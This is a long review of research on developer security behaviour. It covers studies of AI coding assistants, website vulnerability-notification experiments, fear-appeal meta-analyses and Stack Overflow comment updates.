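Developers who use an AI assistant write less of the code themselves, so its security depends more on what they ask for and what they check. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers do a programming task with Google's Gemini CLI. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, although the researchers had just interviewed them about it. (One passage in the paper puts this number at 12, probably by confusing it with the number who missed the flaws.)

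Only two found security problems not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the assistant's code accepted any user ID in a request without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and the assistant pointed out that attackers could overload the server.

Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. Their study can't show that AI caused this, because nobody did the tasks without it. People in the early password studies had no AI assistants, and they also neglected security when nobody asked for it. One of the 14 participants said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result in his real job, so the artificial setting probably made people less careful.

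In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks in Java. One was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get permission to read a user's Gmail account. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and the other without it. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 20 of 22 developers got their code to work with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

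None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told everyone that they would judge the code's security. For example, nobody's code for the encrypted connection checked that the certificate belonged to the right server. Only seven people mentioned security in their prompts, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. Most participants were still confident their code was secure.

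This seems to contradict the password studies, where an instruction helped a lot, but the instructions and the standards differed. "Store the password securely" points to one well-known problem, while a general announcement that security counts leaves developers to work out what might be wrong. Mousavi and colleagues also looked for solutions with no known mistakes, a test that many of the improved password programs would fail too.

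*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, also found that AI made little difference to security. The researchers asked 159 developers to build a small web application and pay attention to security. Those who used the free or paid version of Google's Gemini did not write significantly safer code than those who used no AI, but more experienced programmers wrote significantly safer code than less experienced ones. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

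Warnings about the assistant's own suggestions help only some developers. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers a manipulated chatbot that recommended MD5, an outdated hashing method, for storing passwords. The researchers notified some of the freelancers about insecure recommendations, but 32% of this group still accepted the weak code, wrongly believing it was secure. This percentage is imprecise because the study had only 76 participants in four conditions, but it is similar to the 27% who did not fix their code after the PyCrypto warning.

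The message can also be directed at the assistant. Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and added a request to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code could use an outdated version of the encryption protocol, and 42% of the missing server checks. It did much worse on the Gmail task, where it didn't mention three of the mistakes. Copilot was running on GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, so current assistants would probably find more of the mistakes.

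Developers may still forget to make such a request, as nearly everyone in these studies did. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, therefore recommends putting security instructions in a file that the assistant reads automatically. This should remove the need to remember, but the results from the Gmail task suggest that the file should list the specific mistakes to avoid, because general instructions are not enough.

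## Does it matter who sends a warning, by what channel and in what words?

Experiments with programming tools have had too few participants to compare several versions of a warning. Researchers who notify website and server operators can compare versions on a far larger scale. Most of their experiments found that any notice worked better than none. Mentioning the law and fines made a large difference in the experiment that tried it, but most other changes of sender or wording had little effect.

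Only some of the recipients are developers. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) surveyed German website owners who had received such a notice. Of those who had solved the problem, 38% did so without help and 31% asked an outside service provider to do it. The results therefore apply best to developers who also run a site or server, and less well to those who maintain a library.

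### A letter from legal researchers

Maass and colleagues looked for an easily fixed problem that every website owner had a reason to fix. They chose a setting in Google Analytics, a service that records how visitors use a website. The setting makes Google shorten visitors' IP addresses before storing them. A German court had ruled that leaving it off violated privacy rights, and it was off on 12.7% of the 1.3 million German sites the researchers scanned.

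The sample consisted of 4,754 of these websites, with 4,594 owners. The researchers found the owners' addresses by hand in the contact details that German law requires sites to publish. They randomly assigned owners to a control group or to one of 18 versions of the message, which differed in channel, sender and wording. The message came by letter or email, from a private individual, a computer science group or a law group at another university. The first of the three wordings described harm to visitors' privacy without mentioning the law. The second stated that the site was violating the GDPR, the European data protection law. The third also mentioned the possible fines, up to 4% of annual turnover.

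The first messages went out in July 2019, with a reminder a month later. After about two months, these shares of owners had fixed the problem:

| Sender and channel | Privacy | GDPR | GDPR and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual, email | 36.5% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Computer scientists, email | 33.9% | 53.0% | 60.7% |
| Legal researchers, email | 44.4% | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| Private individual, letter | 47.1% | 67.0% | 69.1% |
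| Computer scientists, letter | 44.2% | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Legal researchers, letter | 55.3%* | 58.7%* | 76.3% |

In the control group, 9.2% fixed the problem. Each letter group had about 290 owners and each email group nearly 150, so the fix rate for any one email group could be off by about eight percentage points.

The best and worst messages, at 76.3% and 33.9%, differ in sender, channel and wording. The researchers tested every combination of the three (a full factorial design), so their effects can be separated by changing one at a time. Mentioning the GDPR and the fines in the computer scientists' email raises the rate from 33.9% to 60.7%. Sending that text as a letter raises it to 64.6%, and sending the letter from the legal researchers raises it to 76.3%. The size of each effect depends on the order of the changes, but in every order wording accounts for 20 to 27 of the 42 percentage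 points, and channel and sender for 4 to 12 each.

The two figures with asterisks are unreliable. By mistake, everyone who was due a reminder letter from the legal researchers got the version with fines, even if their first letter had mentioned only privacy or the GDPR. The cleanest averages therefore come from the weeks before the reminders, when 41% of the notified owners and 7% of the control group had fixed the problem:

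| What varied | Share fixed before the reminders |
|---|---|
| Wording | Privacy 30.4%, GDPR 43.4%, GDPR and fines 49.9% |
| Channel | Email 33.7%, letter 44.4% |
| Sender | Computer scientists 38.6%, private individual 40.1%, legal researchers 45.0% |

All the differences between wordings were statistically significant, as was the difference between letters and emails. Among the senders, only the difference between the legal researchers and the computer scientists was significant. The two groups worked at different universities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their profession from that of their university. It also can't show whether letters did better because people took them more seriously or because they didn't have to pass a spam filter.

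Because of the mistake with the reminders, some owners who had ignored a milder letter read about fines for the first time in the reminder. Surprisingly, only about 30% of them then fixed the problem, compared with 45% of owners who had ignored a first letter that mentioned fines. Maass and colleagues think some people recognized the letterhead and didn't read the reminder. If so, owners who get a mild first letter may not read a later one that explains how serious the problem is.

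These high rates also depended on the problem, because owners gave up almost nothing by fixing it. Of those who fixed it, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether, and nearly a fifth of the owners in the survey hadn't known that their site used it.

### Experiments in which sender and wording mattered little

For *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) notified the owners of 581 hacked German websites. The attackers had added hidden redirects that sent people who clicked on certain search results to a fake pharmacy or a fraudulent casino. Anyone who opened the site directly saw nothing unusual. Another 205 sites formed the control group.

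The emails came from a university, the site's hosting provider or the CERT of Germany's federal IT security office. Their wording was neutral, technical (the host might block the site) or reputational (the site's good name might suffer). After eight weeks and one reminder, 42% of the notified sites had removed the redirects.

The researchers compared the groups by the average time to a fix within those eight weeks. It was 51.6 days in the control group and between 39.6 and 41.9 days for the three senders. All three senders led to significantly faster fixes than no notice, but they didn't differ significantly among themselves. The averages for the three wordings were also close, at 42.6 days for the neutral one, 40.1 for the technical one and 39.0 for the reputational one.

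The comparison of wordings is more reliable than the comparison of senders, because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, while the two hosting companies, IONOS and GoDaddy, wrote only to their own customers, who may differ from other website owners. The researchers also kept the websites of schools, hospitals and doctors out of the control group because they thought it was too important to inform their owners.

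A larger experiment also found no effect of wording. For *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (2018), Zeng, Li and colleagues sent 21,000 notices about faulty settings for HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and kept 8,000 sites as a control group. Where sites had outdated encryption or an incomplete certificate, 7% to 34% of notified owners fixed the problem within 56 days, depending on the fault. These rates were less than ten percentage points above those in the control group. Notices made no detectable difference for certificates about to expire, because 85% to 90% of owners in the control group renewed them anyway.

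For incomplete certificates, the researchers compared a message about the harm to visitors with one that explained the technical fault. For outdated encryption, they compared a general subject line with a specific one. They also compared English messages with translations into the site's language. None of these changes made a detectable difference. Each version went to about 1,000 sites, enough to detect a difference of roughly six percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

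Both texts about incomplete certificates, however, told owners that some browsers were already blocking their visitors with a security warning, and both gave instructions for fixing the fault. The experiment shows that the way the rest of the message explained the problem made little difference. It doesn't show that owners would have responded as well without being told about the blocking or how to fix the fault.

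### How much detail to include

More detailed warnings seem to lead to more fixes, and Zeng and colleagues cite three earlier experiments that found this. In one, *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned the people running misconfigured firewalls, industrial control systems and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They also found that English messages worked better than translated ones, perhaps because recipients were suspicious when an American university wrote to them in their own language. Zeng and colleagues could not repeat this result with messages from Google, whose messages people expect to be translated.

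In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up their experiment with 44,790 websites by testing six kinds of email on more than 24,000 domains. About 9,700 domains exposed the folder in which Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, keeps a project's history. Outsiders could use that folder to download the source code and any passwords in it. The other domains ran outdated versions of WordPress.

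| Type of email | Exposed Git folder fixed | WordPress fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text from a named researcher | 25.8% | 16.2% |
| The same with a digital signature | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| The same from "Vulnerability Notification" | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Formatted, with an attached logo | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| Formatted, with a logo that showed whether people opened it | 24.2% | 15.8% |
| Friendly note without technical details | 20.4% | 15.9% |
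| No email (control group) | 13.0% | 14.2% |

All six emails significantly increased fixes of the Git problem. For WordPress, only the email from "Vulnerability Notification" significantly increased fixes, and no version was significantly better than all the others. A digital signature, which lets recipients check that the sender's address isn't forged, did not help. The friendly note asked for the right contact person and gave the details only to those who answered. Its recipients were the most likely to read the full report but the least likely to fix an exposed Git folder, although this group was small.

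Of the people in these experiments, the operators with exposed Git folders are probably the most similar to developers. Between 73% and 81% of those who opened the full report fixed the problem, compared with 33% to 42% of the WordPress owners. But even among the Git operators, only 9% to 13% opened it. As in the earlier experiment, most of the drop-off happened before recipients read the details.

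Several people in the survey by Stock and colleagues asked for all the information in the email instead of a separate report, because a link from a stranger looked like phishing, a trick to steal passwords. But putting everything in the email had backfired with WordPress owners in the earlier experiment, perhaps because of spam filters, so the format people prefer may be less likely to reach them.

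### Email, letters, phone calls and Google

Spam filters can stop a large share of emailed warnings. In the group whose emails included a logo that recorded openings, people opened 10% of the messages sent to Google's mail servers, compared with 37% to 45% of those sent elsewhere. Stock and colleagues think Google's filter was responsible, though differences between the recipients could explain part of the gap.

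They then tried to reach 364 domains whose owners had shown no sign of receiving the earlier emails:

| Channel | Domains contacted | Opened the report | Fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| Email address from the website | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact form | 69 | 8 | 5 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 | 4 |
| Phone | 46 | 8 | 4 |

These numbers are too small to rank letters, forms, social media and phone calls. Email was also at an unfair disadvantage, because none of these owners had reacted to it before. But the experiment shows that people who miss a warning by email can sometimes be reached another way. This took about 60 hours for 19 fixes, or about three hours per fix.

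Letters cost less per fix when the recipients haven't already ignored several emails. Maass and colleagues spent around €5,000 on postage. By the end of their study, owners who got letters had fixed the problem 11 percentage points more often than those who got emails. The difference amounts to about 300 additional fixes at roughly €17 each, not counting labour.

Warnings might work better through a channel that people have signed up for. Zeng and colleagues sent two thirds of their notices through Google Search Console, which tells website owners about problems with their sites. They sent the rest by email from a university to the contacts in the sites' registration records. Recipients read about 60% of the Search Console messages, and in the survey they rated these messages as more trustworthy than the emails.

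The paper's evidence that Search Console was more effective than email is weak, though it appears in the list of findings. When the researchers compared the two channels using only sites they could reach through both, they found no significant difference. In a separate statistical model, Search Console did slightly better for two of the faults, and the university's emails did slightly better for a third. The sender also differed between the channels, because Google didn't let the university send messages through Search Console. And owners who had signed up for Search Console were more likely to fix some faults even without a notice, so a simple comparison would make the channel look more effective than it is.

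### Why the experiments disagree

| Problem | Fixed after a notice | Fixed in the control group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Analytics setting | 56.6% | 9.2% | About 2 months |
| Hidden redirects | 42.0% | 10 to 12 days slower on average | 8 weeks |
| Outdated encryption or incomplete certificate | 7% to 34% | Less than 10 points lower | 8 weeks |
| Exposed Git folder | 24.1% | 13.0% | 6 weeks |
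| Outdated WordPress | 16.5% | 14.2% | 6 weeks |
| Heartbleed | About 40% | About 27% | 8 days |

The type of problem explains much of the variation. Changing a setting in Google Analytics takes a few minutes and breaks nothing. Hidden redirects are hard to find, and one owner told Hennig and colleagues that searching for the cause would cost more than building a new website. Some site owners wanted to keep outdated encryption so that people with old devices could still connect.

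A direct notice can help even when people have already heard about a flaw, perhaps by showing them that their own server is affected. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read data from a server's memory. It became worldwide news in April 2014. Durumeric, Li and colleagues notified operators whose servers were still vulnerable (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). According to Zeng and colleagues, the notices raised the rate of fixes within eight days by 47%, or 13 percentage points. Maass and colleagues report that all 17 operators who answered a question about the flaw already knew about it.

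But sometimes the pressure to fix a problem is already so strong that a notice makes no measurable difference. In 2018, the makers of Chrome and Firefox were about to block websites with certificates from the company Symantec, after finding serious faults in how it issued them. Zeng and colleagues notified 665 affected sites and left another 50 unnotified as a control group. By the end, 88% of each group had replaced their certificates. With only 50 sites in the control group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

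Legal liability is the most important difference between the experiments on wording. Of these, only Maass and colleagues told owners they were breaking a law. Hennig and colleagues also wanted to test a legal wording, but dropped the idea after consulting the police and legal experts, because it was unclear whether owners of hacked sites were liable. Their results therefore don't contradict the GDPR finding. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Utz and colleagues in which notices that mentioned fines again led to more fixes.

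Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients consider whether the sender could plausibly penalize them for doing nothing. This would explain why warnings from legal researchers worked better than those from computer scientists. It might also explain why warnings from the private individual, whom survey respondents trusted least, worked about as well as the computer scientists' did. In Germany, competitors can send a formal warning and charge the recipient for it, so recipients may fear that a stranger's letter citing the GDPR will lead to a bill.

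The experiment with hacked sites doesn't support this idea. A hosting provider can take a website offline, but its threat to do so worked no better than its neutral message. However, only 54 owners got the threat from their host, and the two companies phrased it differently.

Low statistical power could have hidden a moderate effect of wording from Hennig and colleagues. They sent each wording to about 190 sites and could analyze the timing for only some of them. Their data are compatible with sites acting ten days sooner on the reputational wording than on the neutral one, which would be nearly as large as the effect of sending a notice at all. But they would probably have noticed if one of their wordings had raised the fix rate by 20 percentage points, as mentioning the GDPR and fines did.

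A legal argument could therefore be powerful with developers where a real legal duty exists, for example when a company's code handles customers' data. It is probably of little use with a volunteer who faces no penalty for a flaw. A sender who exaggerates the legal risk would also give recipients a good reason to distrust the next warning.

### Why people distrust unexpected warnings

*Standing out among the daily spam* (Hennig, Neusser et al., 2022) reports on 2021 interviews with 25 German website owners whose sites had been hacked to manipulate search results. Nearly all who had received a notice took it for spam or said they generally distrusted such messages. Their reasons included vague explanations, a missing signature, an attached Excel file and a police officer calling from a cell phone.

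A well-known sender doesn't reliably solve this problem. Fourteen of the 25 couldn't immediately name a suitable sender or said they didn't care who it was. One pointed out that criminals also pretend to be the police. Those who named an organization often had a personal connection to it, such as a son who had studied there. In the later experiment, the official sender made the message less believable to one owner, who thought it implausible that a federal office would check an unimportant website for free.

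All but three of the 25 described some way of verifying a notice. Nine searched for the sender online, eight called or wrote back, and seven tried to reproduce the problem. Hennig and colleagues conclude that being able to verify a message matters more than the sender's reputation. They recommend describing the problem clearly, explaining why the sender is writing, and giving contact details. A phone number in the message isn't proof, since a scammer could include one too. Some recipients of the Google Analytics notices looked up the university's number themselves.

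Maass and colleagues also gave every recipient a link to an online tool that checked the Google Analytics setting. About two thirds of the owners who fixed the problem used the tool, compared with roughly a fifth of those who didn't fix it. In the survey, 87% of the people who rated the tool found it helpful. The messages presented it as an independent service, but the researchers secretly ran it.

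These figures don't prove that the tool led to more fixes, because owners who had already decided to act had more reason to use it. *Make notifications great again* found no significant difference between notices with and without such a tool. A tool can only influence owners who read the message, and many never do. Hennig and colleagues interviewed 42 owners who had not removed the redirects. Fourteen had overlooked the email or couldn't remember it, and eleven had read it but thought it was spam.

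People who try to verify a warning can also get the wrong answer. The emails about hidden redirects explained how to find them with a special search, but four of the 42 owners couldn't reproduce the problem, and one of these admitted not reading the instructions carefully. Eleven thought the problem had already been fixed. In the earlier interviews, one owner trusted a notice from the hosting provider and forwarded it to an outside technician, who declared it a false alarm. A sender who invites people to check a warning therefore has to make sure that the check works, because people who can't reproduce the problem may conclude that they are safe.

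## Does alarm persuade technical readers or put them off?

Threatening website owners with fines made them more likely to fix a privacy problem. On average, frightening messages are somewhat persuasive, especially if they also offer a remedy. Most experiments therefore contradict the common security advice that scaring anyone is a mistake. UW Bothell's *Why companies should stop scaring employees about cybersecurity* (2022), for example, says "Fear doesn't work." But hardly any of the experiments involved developers, and in the one that came closest to doing so, describing possible attacks made a warning letter less effective.

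### Weighing the threat against the remedy

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how people respond to fear appeals. *Design Elements that Promote the use of Fake Website Detection Tools* (2013) summarizes his later revision, in which people judge a threat by how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). They judge their ability to cope by whether the remedy works (response efficacy), whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy), and how much time, effort and money it would take.

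Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) also tries to explain why fear appeals fail. According to *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019), its central prediction is that people who see a serious threat will try to control the danger if they also see a remedy they can use. Otherwise, they will try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the danger.

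Suppose a developer reads this warning: "Attackers can take over your server through a flaw in your web library, and they are already attacking applications like yours." Severity and susceptibility are both high. If the warning ends there, the developer may not know of a fix, or may expect an upgrade to break the application. In either case, Witte's model predicts a defensive reaction, such as deciding that nobody would bother to attack this site.

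Now suppose the warning continues: "Version 4.2.1 fixes the flaw. This command installs it in a minute, and you don't need to change your code." The threat is the same, but the developer now has a remedy that seems effective and easy, so the model predicts that he or she will install it. The longer warning should also work better according to Rogers's theory, but that theory is mainly about how people come to protect themselves and covers denial less.

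Renaud and Dupuis cite an argument that severity and susceptibility multiply, so a threat motivates nobody if either is near zero. Developers would then have no reason to act on a flaw with the maximum severity score if they thought attackers couldn't reach it. *Integrating PETs into Software Applications* (2024), which is about teaching developers to use privacy-enhancing technologies, similarly proposes that developers consider severity only once they accept that their own software is susceptible. This would explain why some developers dismissed alerts about vulnerable packages, saying the flaw didn't apply to them.

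### Does fear backfire?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none. The fear appeals had an average effect on attitudes, intentions and behavior of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. If half of the comparison group followed the advice, an effect of this size would mean that about 61% of the fear-appeal group did.

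| Comparison | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fear appeals that said the remedy works or is feasible | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Fear appeals that said neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Fear appeals for a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Fear appeals for a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Very frightening messages compared with moderately frightening ones | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

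Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals significantly backfired. Even appeals with no efficacy message did more good than harm on average. The last row doesn't support the idea that strong fear works less well than moderate fear, but it comes from only 21 samples and has a wide interval. A sender who has already made the danger clear probably gains nothing by making it sound worse.

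Frightening messages sometimes seem to backfire in individual experiments. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help. The frightening message had an effect of d = 1.40 when it told them that seeking help would be easy and −0.60 when it told them it would be hard. Witte's model predicts this pattern, but each figure comes from only 22 people, and the negative one could easily be due to chance.

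Fear can also make some people defensive without reducing the average response. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals changed behavior most when they came with a convincing remedy, and caused the most defensive reactions when they didn't.

The evidence is weaker for what people do than for what they think or intend. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok limited their review to experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and found six. In these, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, of which only one measured behavior. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

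Researchers also disagree about whether it matters more to tell people that a remedy works or that they can carry it out. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, concluded that people's confidence in their own ability was especially important, and that information about coping matters more than information about the threat. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons and found otherwise. The average effect was 0.35 for fear appeals that said the remedy works and 0.18 for those that didn't mention this. Telling people they could carry it out made no measurable difference. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that a warning to developers should at least say that the new version fixes the flaw, in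 addition to saying that the update is easy.

### Fear appeals in computer security

About four fifths of the samples in the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues received messages about health, and more than half consisted of university students. Computer security research has also mostly used students and other ordinary users.

In an influential early experiment, Johnston and Warkentin (2010) gave university staff and students a fear appeal about spyware. The appeal affected whether they intended to use protective software, but the effect depended on how severe they thought the threat was and how confident they were in the software and in their own ability to use it. Boss and colleagues (2015) also measured fear and actual behavior, in studies of data backups and anti-malware software. They found that protection motivation theory explained people's responses better when the fear appeal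 was strong.

More recent experiments have also found that fear raises intentions. In *When information security depends on font size*, a threatening and visually prominent warning led to more fear and stronger intentions than a mild and inconspicuous one, although the differences were fairly small. Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings found in *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term* that a fear appeal made people more willing to improve their passwords but left them with largely negative feelings. UW Bothell's statement that fear doesn't work is also based on Dupuis and Renaud's research, but their objection is mainly that it may not work for long.

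Renaud and Dupuis found little evidence on whether alarm persuades technical readers or puts them off. More than half of the security experiments they reviewed didn't measure fear. Researchers usually asked people what they intended to do or had done, without checking their answers. Most studies also observed people only once, so someone who made one backup after a frightening message and then stopped would count as a success.

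Renaud and Dupuis also raise ethical concerns. Fear can distress people who have no means of protecting themselves, and a message aimed at one group can make others complacent. For example, a frightening message to Windows users might lead Apple users to think their own devices are safe. As a caution, Renaud and Dupuis describe a program that gave teenagers lifelike baby dolls to discourage early pregnancy. The first evaluations were positive, but a later one found that participants were more likely to become pregnant.

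In a survey reported in *Developers' Privacy Education* (2022), developers who saw a greater threat were more motivated to write privacy-preserving software (r = 0.38). The correlation between motivation and the GDPR was slightly stronger (r = 0.43). Taken separately, perceived threat and the GDPR explain about 14% and 19% of the variation in motivation. The survey can't show that a more frightening warning would have motivated anyone, because developers who already care about privacy may notice more threats.

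### Describing attacks to website operators

The closest field test is *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021), an experiment with 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed private information. Nearly nine in ten had left a PHPInfo page, which lists a server's software and settings, open to the public. Others exposed things like source code or database backups. Not all the operators were developers, but they were responsible for technical systems, and the faults were easy to fix.

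The researchers randomly assigned operators to a control group or to receive a letter or an email, either with or without a description of how an attacker could use the exposed information. Every message linked to a page with instructions and a tool for checking the site. The researchers sent the messages in June 2018 and counted the sites fixed within a month.

| Message | Without attack scenario | With attack scenario |
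|---|---|---|
| Letter | 64.3% of 287 | 51.9% of 213 |
| Email | 39.3% of 275 | 40.4% of 280 |

In the control group, 4.3% of 304 operators fixed their sites. As in the Google Analytics experiment, letters clearly did better than emails, with 59.0% fixed compared with 40.0%.

The attack scenarios made almost no difference to the fix rate for emails but lowered it for letters by 12.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that drop is about 4 to 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across both channels, operators fixed 45.3% of sites when the message included a scenario and 52.0% when it didn't. This comparison slightly exaggerates the harm, because a smaller share of the messages with scenarios were letters. Weighting the two channels equally reduces the gap to less than six points, which could be due to chance.

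The drop occurred only for PHPInfo pages, where the fix rate for letters fell from 65.2% to 51.1%. With exposed source code and server status pages, more operators fixed the problem when they received the scenario, but these groups were too small to show whether the scenario helped.

The wording may explain this. The plain letter said that the information on a PHPInfo page "should not be publicly accessible for security reasons." The scenario added that attackers could use this information to find outdated software and, in the worst case, gain access to the server. Operators whose software was up to date could reasonably conclude that they were in little danger. The scenario may therefore have raised the apparent severity while lowering the apparent susceptibility.

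Maass and colleagues also suggest that the more detailed explanation made the problem seem less urgent, or that recipients felt pressured and suspected a scam. Neither idea explains why the same text didn't make emails less effective. Letters may have reached different people than emails did, since organizations often publish an email address for technical matters but only a general postal address. The researchers couldn't check this because they hadn't recorded which type of address they used.

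Among the 305 operators who replied or used the checking tool, 87.1% of those who got the scenario fixed their sites, compared with 88.4% of the others. The scenario made little difference to whether these operators fixed their sites. If it put people off, it probably did so before they replied or used the tool.

This result shows that more information about what an attacker could do can make a warning less effective. It doesn't show that fear backfires, because the researchers didn't measure fear, and letters with the scenario still led to 12 times as many fixes as no message. Every message included a remedy, so the experiment also can't show what happens when a frightening warning offers none.

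### What makes a warning alarmist?

Developers who call a warning alarmist may mean that it overstates the threat, that it offers no remedy, or that the sender's earlier warnings were false. The evidence and the solution differ for each complaint.

Experiments on fear appeals provide little evidence about overstatement, because they mostly test warnings about real dangers such as smoking and cancer, and most participants can't check the details. Renaud and Dupuis note that people may reject a message if they think it exaggerates the consequences or comes from an unreliable source. Developers can sometimes test a claim themselves, so exaggeration is riskier with them. Maintainers of curl, for example, have complained about reports that overstate the severity of a flaw.

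The solution is to state when the flaw is dangerous. This can lead to fewer fixes, as it may have done with the PHPInfo letters, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because if the stated conditions are accurate, some of the people who do nothing are right not to act.

A fear appeal is weaker when it offers no remedy, but the meta-analyses don't show that it is worse than sending no warning. If no patch exists yet, the sender can still describe a temporary measure, such as turning off the affected feature, and explain how much protection it gives.

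Earlier false alarms can cause a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing a source that has often been wrong. This differs from habituation, which can happen even if every warning is true. In laboratory experiments by Bliss and colleagues (1995), most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that had proved true. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found a similar pattern in an observational study of tornado warnings in the United States. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths when tornadoes struck.

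A cry-wolf effect also gives senders a reason to exaggerate. Suppose only one in 20 of a scanner's past warnings was correct. A developer who expects the same of the next one will treat a possible loss of 100 hours as an expected loss of five. To get the reaction a perfectly reliable scanner would get by reporting 100 hours, this one would have to report 2,000. If the developer discovers the exaggeration, the next warning will be even less credible. Removing false alarms is the only lasting solution, which is why Google's limit on false positives makes sense even for analyzers that find serious bugs.

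A warning can also put people off without frightening them. Psychological reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom. "You must update immediately" is more likely to cause it than "Version 4.2.1 fixes this flaw," even if both describe the same danger. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 samples totalling 10,658 people to study such language in health messages, because earlier research disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion.

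Open resistance was rare in the field experiments. Only two of the 105 operators who replied to Maass and colleagues were hostile, and they took the message for advertising or fraud. Annoyed people may not reply, so this doesn't rule out reactance. But mentioning fines in the Google Analytics letters was effective, even though it put much more pressure on readers.

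## Why are blunt warnings in forums and code reviews dismissed?

Developers also warn each other in comments on forum answers and in reviews of proposed code, but many of these warnings change nothing. Rudeness may be part of the reason, but researchers have mostly measured how it makes developers feel, not whether it stops them from fixing flaws. A simpler explanation on forums is that the warning often comes after the person who wrote the answer has stopped maintaining it and others have copied the code.

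### Comments on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow users can point out a mistake in an answer by commenting, but the answer stays the same until someone edits it. *Analyzing Comment-Induced Updates on Stack Overflow* (Soni and Nadi, 2019) found that many answers stayed unchanged even after comments that warranted an update. Later papers quote a figure of about 5% but describe it differently. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) attributes it to Soni and Nadi as the share of comments that led to an edit. *Towards Better Answers* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.6% as the share of answers edited after a comment.

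If the 5% figure is a share of comments, it is probably too low. Soni and Nadi's 2019 program matched comments with later edits largely by looking for code that the comment mentioned and the edit added or removed, so it could miss edits that followed a comment in plain words. According to Mai and colleagues, an improved version found only 32% of the real matches in its developers' own test, and 70% of the matches it reported were correct. In a stricter test on Java answers, the figures were 12.6% and 57.1%. If the 2019 program made errors at similar rates, the true share would be between 11% and 23%. Tang and Nadi (2020) report in *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to Recommend Code Maintenance Changes* that the 2019 program made most of its mistakes when judging whether a comment deserved an update.

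Researchers who read the comments themselves got a more favorable result. Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023), in *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, examined 1,221 comments on 384 answers. About half pointed out a problem or asked for more detail. Users addressed 55.3% of these requests within 24 hours but only about 18% of the remainder over the rest of the year, which left 36.5% of all the requests open.

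Security warnings often come after the day the code is posted, because people may discover a flaw years later. By then, the author has usually stopped editing the post. *SOTorrent* (Baltes, Dumani and colleagues, 2018) found that users make 78.2% of all edits on the day of posting, and that 87.4% of edits come from the post's author. One person who had written an outdated answer, quoted by Mai and colleagues, invited others to update it but said, "I honestly would, but I don't have the time." *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that users updated only 20.5% of the answers that someone had noticed were obsolete.

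Other readers could make the edit, but many never see the comment. Stack Overflow hides 4.4 million comments by default, according to *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021). The site favors comments with more votes, but 87% have a score of zero, so votes can't bring most of the important ones to the top.

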